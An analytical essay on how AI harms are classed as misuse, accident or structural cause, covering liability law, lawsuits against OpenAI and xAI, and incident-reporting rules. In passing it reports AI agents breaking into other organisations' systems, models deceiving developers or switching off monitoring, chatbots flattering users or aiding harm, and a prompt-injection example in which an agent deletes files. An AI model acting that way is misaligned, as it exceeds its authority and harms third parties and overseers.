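These ideas are easier to apply to a tyre than to a chatbot. The AI Act describes general-purpose systems as able to serve a variety of purposes, and chatbot advertising often invites people to ask about anything. The think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to identify. An agent's legal category may change if it books a manager's flights one day and shortlists job applicants the next.

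Counting every use that the developer's terms don't forbid as intended seems to give the wrong results, and it lets the developer decide what counts as misuse by how it writes the terms. If a chatbot's terms don't rule out advice on divorce, mushrooms or chest pain, the developer would have intended it to give that advice. If the terms say the chatbot is only for entertainment, most of what people do with it would be misuse.

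Responsibility should probably depend on how people can be expected to use the model, regardless of how its documents describe it. Suppose a developer's terms exclude medical advice, but one in 50 conversations in its records is about medication. After a month of such records, the developer can't credibly call these conversations unforeseeable. Parts of the EU AI Act already take this approach. For the most capable models, "systemic risk" includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health and safety, regardless of the purpose for which the model is supplied.

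The amended rules on intimate images also apply beyond a system's stated purpose and can require adequate safeguards even in a general-purpose chatbot. The European Union's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive accounts. The safeguards must keep up with the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of such images. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them.

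### The argument for developer responsibility

People who want developers to be held responsible for misuse usually argue that developers can foresee it, control the system, and prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else.

Companies' own filings provide some evidence of foresight. Allmendinger and colleagues found that in 852 of 1,901 incidents (45%), a company involved had already disclosed that type of risk to its investors. Most of these incidents were system failures rather than misuse, and many of the disclosures were general remarks about AI, so the disclosures show only that companies had thought of the type of harm. Foreseeing fraud in general doesn't tell a developer which customer is a fraudster, but the developer can still take precautions that don't require knowing this, such as a spending limit or an output filter.

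A developer's control over its model depends on how it releases it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can filter answers, suspend accounts and change the model overnight, but a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can do none of this afterwards. That developer still chose to publish, and it could have tested what people would do with the model. The Future of Life Institute's draft would free a developer from responsibility only if someone else altered the model "substantially and unforeseeably". People strip the safeguards from downloadable models often enough for this to be foreseeable, so the developer would often stay liable for versions it had never seen.

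One argument from economic analysis of law is that responsibility should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose 10,000 people a year each ask an image generator to undress someone in a photograph. A filter that stops 9,000 of them costs $200,000 a year, or about $22 per image prevented. Tracing all 10,000 users at $1,000 each would cost $10 million, and the images would already exist.

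The same reasoning gives a different result for fundraising letters, where honest and fraudulent requests can look identical. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests for such letters, 10,000 of them from fraudsters. A filter that can't distinguish them would have to refuse 90% of all requests to stop 9,000 fraudulent ones, and would also refuse 891,000 honest ones. Banks, which can see where the money goes, are probably better placed to prevent this harm.

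### The argument for user responsibility

The argument against holding developers responsible is that users choose what to do, nearly all useful tools can also do harm, and developers see little of what happens outside the conversation.

A user who sets out to defraud someone is clearly to blame, but a developer who ignored an obvious danger can also be responsible, just as the maker of a defective lock can share responsibility for a burglary. A chatbot may also influence the user's decision to cause harm. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fueled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then made a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. If that is what happened, the conversation partly produced the user's intention, so it would be strange to treat that intention as an independent cause.

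The worry that liability would make tools less useful is stronger. A developer who must pay for every crime involving its model will train it to refuse many legitimate requests, such as a nurse's questions about lethal doses. This is a reason to limit developers' duties to reasonable precautions, but not to eliminate those duties. Courts applying a negligence standard can already consider how much a safeguard would hinder legitimate users.

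A doctor can examine the patient and check a treatment plan, whereas the developer sees only the text. This is a good reason to hold professionals responsible, and the RISE Act, a bill in the US Senate, divides responsibility this way. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, doctors and lawyers would stay liable to the people they serve. Developers would gain protection from lawsuits by publishing details such as intended uses and known failure modes, and would lose it if they acted recklessly or took more than 30 days to report a newly discovered flaw.

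How much a developer can see is partly its own choice, since it can decide whether to look for patterns of abuse. But more monitoring would intrude on the privacy of users who are doing nothing wrong. In private use, there may be no professional to catch a mistake, and the developer's systems may be the only ones that have the whole conversation.

These arguments suggest dividing responsibility according to where the evidence of harm is. The developer is well placed to act when the danger is apparent in the conversation or the output, but the user or deployer should bear more of the responsibility when it depends on facts that only they know. Catastrophic harms are an awkward case because the developer may know little about a particular attacker but is best able to test what its model could do. Legislators and campaigners have reached opposite conclusions about these harms. The Illinois General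 Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" if they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would make developers pay for catastrophic harms even if nobody could prove negligence or a defect.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family, discussed methods with him and offered to help write a suicide note, and that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm.

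In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. It noted that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

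Breaking the terms of use is good evidence that someone used a product outside its intended purpose, but it does little to show that the use was unforeseeable. A company that prohibits using its chatbot for self-harm has evidently thought of the possibility. Teenagers also predictably use products meant for adults. On foreseeability alone, OpenAI would find it hard to meet California's standard for a complete defence.

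The company may have a better argument on causation, because it says Adam had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT. The warnings also help its case, since they show that the safeguards worked at least some of the time. His parents could reply that 100 warnings show the system detected the danger and continued the conversation. The case is very different from the fundraising letter, because the danger was in the conversation itself.

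The argument from free choice is weak here. A 16-year-old in a crisis is much less able than an adult fraudster to make a considered decision, and the person OpenAI accuses of misuse is also the person who died. If a jury found both Adam and the company at fault, it could reduce the damages. It would have to decide how much care it could fairly expect of him.

No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence in the case yet, but similar claims have multiplied. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, a group that helped bring the Raines' case, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California's courts before adding four more in October 2026. Many of them are now part of one coordinated proceeding, so a ruling on misuse there could affect several families.

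### The sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X replied to photographs of women by asking Grok to put them in bikinis or take off their clothes. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

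Musk put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The users chose freely, and many knew exactly what they were doing. But xAI ran the model, and the same corporate group ran the network where the requests and images appeared, so it could clearly see both.

xAI's response is the best evidence of its control. It first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which did not protect the women from those subscribers. In mid-January it announced it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. If xAI could introduce this restriction within weeks, it is fair to ask why it didn't do so at launch, since nudification apps had already shown how people would use such a tool.

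The only thing xAI could not tell was whether the person pictured had consented, since a woman's request for a picture of herself in a bikini could look the same as a stranger's request for one of her. This justifies some uncertainty about individual images, but it hardly explains millions of them, and no plausible account of consent covers the images of children.

Judging Grok only by its specification would reward xAI for promising less. The test in the amended AI Act is whether adequate safeguards existed, whatever the developer had promised. The rule came too late to cover the images of early 2026, but it would apply if the same thing happened in the EU today.

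Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that Grok accounted for 87% of the AI-generated files connected to deepfake attacks in the first half of 2026, according to Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection tools. The figure is a share of files, so one episode with a very large number of images could account for most of it. It doesn't show that Grok was used in 87% of attacks, or that its users were more malicious than other people.

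The victims' position also differs from Adam Raine's. They had not used Grok, so nobody could cite misuse by them to reduce their compensation. A court would only have to divide responsibility between xAI and the people who made the requests. Under the EU's new directive, a victim of a similar episode could claim the full amount from the developer if the tool was defective, but she would need a medically recognised psychological injury, not just humiliation.

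### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix write that the main accusation is that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The alleged harms include assisting with suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging delusions.

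Users' misuse matters much less when an attorney general alleges deception, because the question is whether what the company told the public matched what it knew or should have known about its product. If a company advertises an app as suitable for 13-year-olds, it can't easily defend that claim by showing that a 13-year-old misused the app. OpenAI could still argue that its statements assumed normal use, or that no reasonable parent would have understood them as a guarantee. The company says it has built protections for different ages.

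The complaints also allege that some safeguards are easy to bypass. In a private injury claim, OpenAI might argue that a user who bypassed them was misusing the product. In the states' cases, the ease of bypassing them supports the allegation that the company exaggerated the product's safety. The states also allege that OpenAI's models flatter users and imitate human emotion to keep them engaged, which would be a design fault even if every user followed the terms.

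The suits also concern harm that no user requested. They cite the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Iowa has brought a separate count over how the company tests autonomous agents. A misuse defence does not obviously apply there, because OpenAI was the only user.

### Liability for what no user intended

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, meaning people other than the developer and its customer, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives are behind the draft. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

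The proposal fits the argument for developer responsibility well when an agent acts on its own initiative. The victim never agreed to any terms, the user didn't ask for the harm, and the developer trained the agent. If victims could sue only the user, the victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face might be left suing someone who had done nothing wrong. But a deployer may have contributed to the harm by giving the agent passwords it didn't need, and a developer that had to pay for that carelessness would want a way to recover part of the money.

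Other proposals would divide responsibility differently. The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the developer's share, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to make users waive their rights or to limit their own liability unreasonably.

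A developer's liability under the SAFE AI Act will depend largely on how the Act's sponsors define "unintended". Suppose an attacker hides instructions on a web page, and a customer's agent reads them and deletes another company's files. Only the attacker intended the deletion. If "unintended" refers to the developer's intention, the developer would be liable for nearly every successful attack of this kind, however careful it had been. If an attacker's intention is enough to exclude liability, the developer could escape it even when its safeguards were poor. The sponsors could avoid both results with a test of whether the developer should have foreseen the attack and could reasonably have prevented it, but this would bring back the argument about what counts as foreseeable.

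## How calling a harm misuse or accident affects blame and regulation

What people call a harm affects how they investigate it as well as who is legally liable. They usually look for a culprit if they call it misuse and for a fault in the system if they call it an accident. Either way, they may stop before asking why the culprit had such an easy target or why nobody had fixed the fault.

### Structural causes

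In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that analysts who sort AI risks into misuse and accidents overlook many of the causes.

1. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm: the person who misused the technology, or the system that behaved in an unintended way.
2. Policymakers then choose remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for individuals.
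3. The chain of causes is often much longer. Technology changes people's incentives, and incentives change how people build and use technology.
4. In many situations, changing what one person or company does would leave the risk about the same.

"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" concludes that policymakers should also take a structural perspective by examining the incentives and competition around a technology. It compares this to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche instead of asking who set it off.

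Calling a harm an "accident" need not limit attention to the last step, since a good investigation of a plane crash also examines maintenance, training and management. The more important claim, about changing one company's behaviour, depends on how many companies there are. Suppose ten companies compete, and each has a 20% chance of releasing a dangerous system this year because it fears falling behind. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Making one company perfectly careful lowers this only to 87%, whereas halving the chance for all ten lowers it to 65%. With just two companies, the chance starts at 36% and falls to 20% if one becomes perfectly careful, or to 19% if the chance is halved for both. The structural argument is therefore strongest when many companies can cause the harm.

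Incentives and technology can affect each other. AI might help a state find missiles and submarines that its rival thought were hidden. The rival might then strike first in a crisis because it feared losing its ability to retaliate. Nobody would have misused the AI, it would have worked, and the weapons might not contain any AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

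Their example of incentives causing harm through AI is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They worried that overly sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

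If one engineer had insisted on keeping the brake enabled, this crash might not have happened. The structural explanation is more useful for preventing the next crash, because another team under the same pressure could easily make the same choice. Investigators still need to find out who disabled the brake and what they knew.

### Does "accident" excuse anyone?

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to using either word for existential risks ("x-risks") such as human extinction caused by AI. Krueger argues that "misuse" wrongly suggests a malicious actor, since almost nobody wants such an outcome, and that "accident" makes the outcome sound unpredictable, when the people who built the system should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. In the comments, Krueger writes that "a known side-effect is not an accident". The post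 itself predicts that most people would accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to Krueger that people do blame companies for accidents involving their products. For example, people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners accidents and blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that "accident" would lead people to think developers just need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that discourage care.

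Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended the distinction itself. Byrnes wants to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. Newcomers often assume that talk of extinction refers to the second case, even after Byrnes has repeatedly explained otherwise. Byrnes also pointed out that the Three Mile Island nuclear plant failure was called an "accident", yet the presidential commission that investigated it assigned plenty of blame.

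But Byrnes agreed that misuse and accident should not be the only two options. If two countries at war each used AI to win and everyone died in the crossfire, both systems might have done what their designers intended without either side counting as a "bad actor". Krueger clarified that he mainly objected to treating the two words as a dichotomy.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what "accident" implies, and people use the word differently. One commenter noted that road safety specialists are abandoning it because it suggests nobody is to blame. Another proposed replacing it with "recklessness", but Rob Bensinger replied that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would assume the warning was about someone else.

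The participants argue mainly from examples of how people speak. An experiment like Knobe's could test the question better, by describing the same crash as an "accident" to some people and a "collision" to others, then asking how much they blame the manufacturer. Until someone runs that experiment, "malfunction" or "side effect" seems a safer label than "accident".

### When several causes combine

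In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author describe structure as a perspective that applies to any risk, including misuse and accidents. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but a researcher can still ask how much incentives contributed to a particular risk, or how much changing them would reduce it.

The post lists the Uber crash as a case with structural causes that one could also call an accident. A commenter found this too generous, because the engineers must have known that switching off the brake would make the car less safe. The co-author largely agreed and later offered a simpler view, that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and "often it's a complicated mixture of all three". Sorting cases by which of these is "mostly" responsible seemed unclear and unnecessary to the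 co-author.

A single deepfake advertisement can involve misuse, malfunction and unintended consequences. The scammer wants the victim's money, the social network's checks miss the fake, and the network earns money from the advertisements it accepts.

Some of these causes are harder to record than others. Almost every company has some financial reason to move quickly, so a yes-or-no database field for structural causes would almost always be "yes". It would be more informative to record the specific pressure and the evidence for it, such as engineers' fear that their unit would close.

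### The remedy each label suggests

To prevent misuse, people try to change what a malicious person wants or can access. To prevent failures, they try to improve the system and its engineers' work, and to address structural problems, they try to change the incentives everyone faces. The table combines remedies from Chin and from Zwetsloot and Dafoe with the recalls used for faulty cars.

| Label | Likely question | Typical remedies |
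|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Who did it, and how did they get access? | Identity checks, monitoring, policing, stronger model security, review of dangerous research before publication |
| Failure | What went wrong in the system or its design? | Testing, recalls, root-cause analysis, research on making systems robust and understandable |
| Structural cause | Why was the risky choice attractive? | Rules that bind all competitors, legal liability, international agreements |

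A rule requiring every company to keep the emergency brake on might have prevented the Uber crash, because no team could then gain an advantage by switching it off. Better cameras would not have helped if the car had already detected the victim.

Suppose two companies each have to decide whether to spend three months testing a product. The table shows what one of them earns, in millions of dollars, depending on what its rival does.

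| | The rival tests | The rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **The company tests** | 50 | 20 |
| **The company skips testing** | 70 | 40 |

Skipping the tests earns the company $20 million more than running them, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip and earn $40 million each, although each would have earned $50 million if both had tested. Asking one company to be more careful means asking it to give up $20 million. A fine of more than $20 million would make testing the better choice for both, provided the regulator always catches a company that skips. If the regulator catches only half of the companies that skip, the fine has to exceed $40 million.

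Zwetsloot and Dafoe say the biggest practical obstacle to such rules within a country is usually that regulators lack resources and competence. Between countries, there is also no common authority to impose a fine. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as evidence that rivals can still agree on limits when they share a risk.

A single label can be reasonable for a particular job. If someone tried to become a dictator using AI and the system escaped control, Bensinger would count it as an accident, because the person's wishes would no longer affect the outcome. That makes sense for an engineer trying to build a controllable system, but less sense for a company deciding whom to sell one to, which should care a great deal about what its customer wants.

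### What triggers a mandatory report

Intent also appears in the rules on what companies must report. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since added duties for developers of frontier models, the most capable ones.

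The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". Sidhu and colleagues quote the Act's definition of that term alongside the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53. The table below sorts them by the intent each implies.

| Trigger | Whose intent it assumes | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| EU: an incident or malfunction | Nobody's in particular | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
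| California: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Usually a thief's or an insider's | Death or bodily injury |
| California: a catastrophic risk that materialises | Nobody's in particular | Yes |
| California: loss of control of a model | No person's | Death or bodily injury |
| California: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Something like the model's own | None, but the behaviour must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

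A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Stealing them meets the first of California's reporting triggers only if someone dies or is injured, so a developer may not have to report a theft that hurts nobody. Yet the developer must report a sufficiently dangerous deception by a model even if no harm has occurred. This is odd, because an early warning would be useful in both cases.

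The deception trigger also requires a developer to judge why its model did something. If the model switches off a monitoring tool, the developer has to decide whether the model used a deceptive technique or made a mistake. A developer that always assumed a mistake would have nothing to report under this trigger. The law sensibly excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it, because otherwise a company that tested thoroughly would have to report more often than one that didn't.

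New York adopted California's definition. An earlier version of its law instead set a threshold based on the scale of the damage, such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in losses. That threshold would have been easier to apply because it didn't depend on what anyone intended, but it would have excluded nearly all warnings.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's deadlines for high-risk systems depend on the type of harm, not its cause: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for most other cases.

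### Is misuse of a working system reportable?

The EU's definition appears to cover misuse, since it includes an "incident" as well as a malfunction and doesn't depend on what anyone intended. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains the reporting duty for high-risk systems, makes this less certain.

The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. By that description, a system that works as planned can't have an incident, even if someone uses it to cause great harm. The Commission's general examples are all failures or surprises, such as misclassifications, drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. Yet the Commission also wants to align its approach with the OECD's, which includes harm from the "use" of a system. One of the Commission's examples of a reportable breach of rights is a credit-scoring system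 that excludes people whose names come from a certain region, and such a system might be doing what the lender wanted.

The Commission could have borrowed a clearer definition from the EU's medical device rules, which it quotes in a footnote. That definition expressly includes "any undesirable side-effect", so a manufacturer can't avoid reporting a harm by showing that its device worked.

The draft also limits reporting to cases in which people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use" and users' unexpected errors. The table applies this limit to software for screening job applicants, assuming the harm is large enough to count.

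| What happens | Does the original provider have to report it? |
|---|---|
| The software wrongly rejects thousands of women | Yes |
| Recruiters rely on biased scores without the human check that the instructions require | Probably, because the shortcut is foreseeable |
| An employer uses the software's ordinary filters to exclude an ethnic group | Unclear: the misuse is foreseeable, but the software works as designed |
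| An employer alters the software in a way nobody could have expected, and uses it to blacklist union members | Probably not |

The excluded ethnic group has suffered the same wrong whether the software or the employer was biased. Requiring a report in both cases would make sense, because the provider could warn other customers or remove the filter. But the provider is the first to judge whether a misuse was foreseeable, and it has a reason to call any embarrassing misuse unforeseeable.

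The duty to investigate fits malfunctions better than misuse. A provider must assess the risk, take corrective action, and tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence if the fault lies in the software. But if an employer chose to discriminate, the important evidence may be in the employer's emails, which the provider can't see.

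Most AI fraud falls outside this duty for a simpler reason: an ordinary voice-cloning service isn't a high-risk system under the Act. It is also unclear how much the duty covers yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponed high-risk obligations as those in the first three sections of Chapter III. The reporting duty is in another chapter, but the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the duty may have little to apply to before December 2027.

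Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company filed no formal report on an incident discovered later, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

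Companies may also hesitate to report incidents because they fear a report will look like a confession. Under the Commission's template for general-purpose models, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This should help, but an injured person's lawyer can still ask what the company knew.

### Voluntary misuse reports

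Anthropic's reports on people who misuse Claude are voluntary, so the company chooses the cases, the timing and the details. A mandatory report has a deadline and a legal definition of what must be reported, so a company can't leave out an embarrassing case that meets the definition.

The voluntary reports have the advantage that anyone can read them, but under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to authorities, not to the public. The public may therefore learn a lot about criminals who misuse a model and much less about faults in products. A company also has more to gain from publishing reports of misuse, since it can take credit for catching the criminal, whereas it has to explain its own mistake when the system is at fault.

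Companies don't always follow this incentive. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their own agents breaking into other organisations' systems. But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such events, and that governments want this to change.

Separate reporting of misuse and malfunction is most likely to miss incidents that involve both. If a user jailbreaks a chatbot, the developer can call the case misuse in a voluntary report, or leave it out, without deciding whether its safeguard malfunctioned. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a report of every serious harm and asking afterwards about the person's intent and the system's weakness.

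### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the US must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the companies' filings disclosed the type of risk behind each of 1,901 incidents, either before the incident or in the next regular filing. Half of the incidents matched no disclosed risk at either time.

| Type of incident | Share that matched no disclosed risk |
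|---|---|
| System failures | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 42% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns | 97% |
| All "social system harms" | 98% |

Social system harms are damage to the information people rely on, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. The filings covered the type of risk involved in only 2% of them, compared with 67% of system failures. The gap grew between 2016–19 and 2024–26, as the share of system failures that matched no disclosed risk fell from 61% to 19% while the share for social system harms stayed close to 100%.

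Companies do not consistently disclose more about accidents than about misuse. In how much companies disclose, fraud is much closer to system failures than to disinformation, although both fraud and disinformation usually involve a person who means to deceive. Cyberattacks and weapons, another malicious category, are among the best-disclosed risks. The system failures category also includes attacks by outsiders, so it does not consist only of accidents.

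Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that disclosure depends on whether a harm costs the company money. A faulty product can lead to lawsuits and lost sales, whereas disinformation harms the public as a whole, so few individuals can make a claim. Fraud falls between the two. Its victims are identifiable, but the company rarely bears their losses, partly because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. This explains the figures better than intent does.

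The study supports this only indirectly, because it measures disclosures, not costs. A company may have said nothing about a harm because the harm cost it nothing, or because it failed to disclose a real cost. Differences between companies don't fully explain the gap, which remains large among the 13 companies that had both system failures and social system harms. But the study didn't test whether giving the same harm a different label changes disclosure, so it can't show that calling a harm misuse makes a company less likely to disclose it.

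### What developers tell users

Developers describe a model's limits and risks in a document called a model card. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 460,000 cards published on Hugging Face by July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substantive content, mostly because the developer had left the template unfilled.

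A language model extracted 37,401 risk mentions, including repeats, from the remaining cards. Rao and colleagues compared them with 967 risks from the MIT repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| Category | Developers' cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Failures and limitations of the system | 37% | Not compared here | 24% |
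| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | Not compared here | 27% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. When developers did mention something relevant, it was often too vague to act on. One card for a video generator listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", but readers can't tell from that whether to expect fraud, harassment or legitimate filmmaking.

Rao and colleagues suggest that developers overlook malicious use because human behaviour is hard to predict. Developers may instead regard misuse as the user's responsibility and keep the card for faults in the model. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it examined only what developers wrote.

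The models may also differ from those in the incidents. Most of the Hugging Face models with identified risks were language models, while much of the recorded fraud used fake video or audio. The developer of a small tool for sorting customer reviews has little reason to warn about deepfakes. A fairer test would compare each fraud with the card for the tool the fraudster used, but news reports seldom identify the tool.
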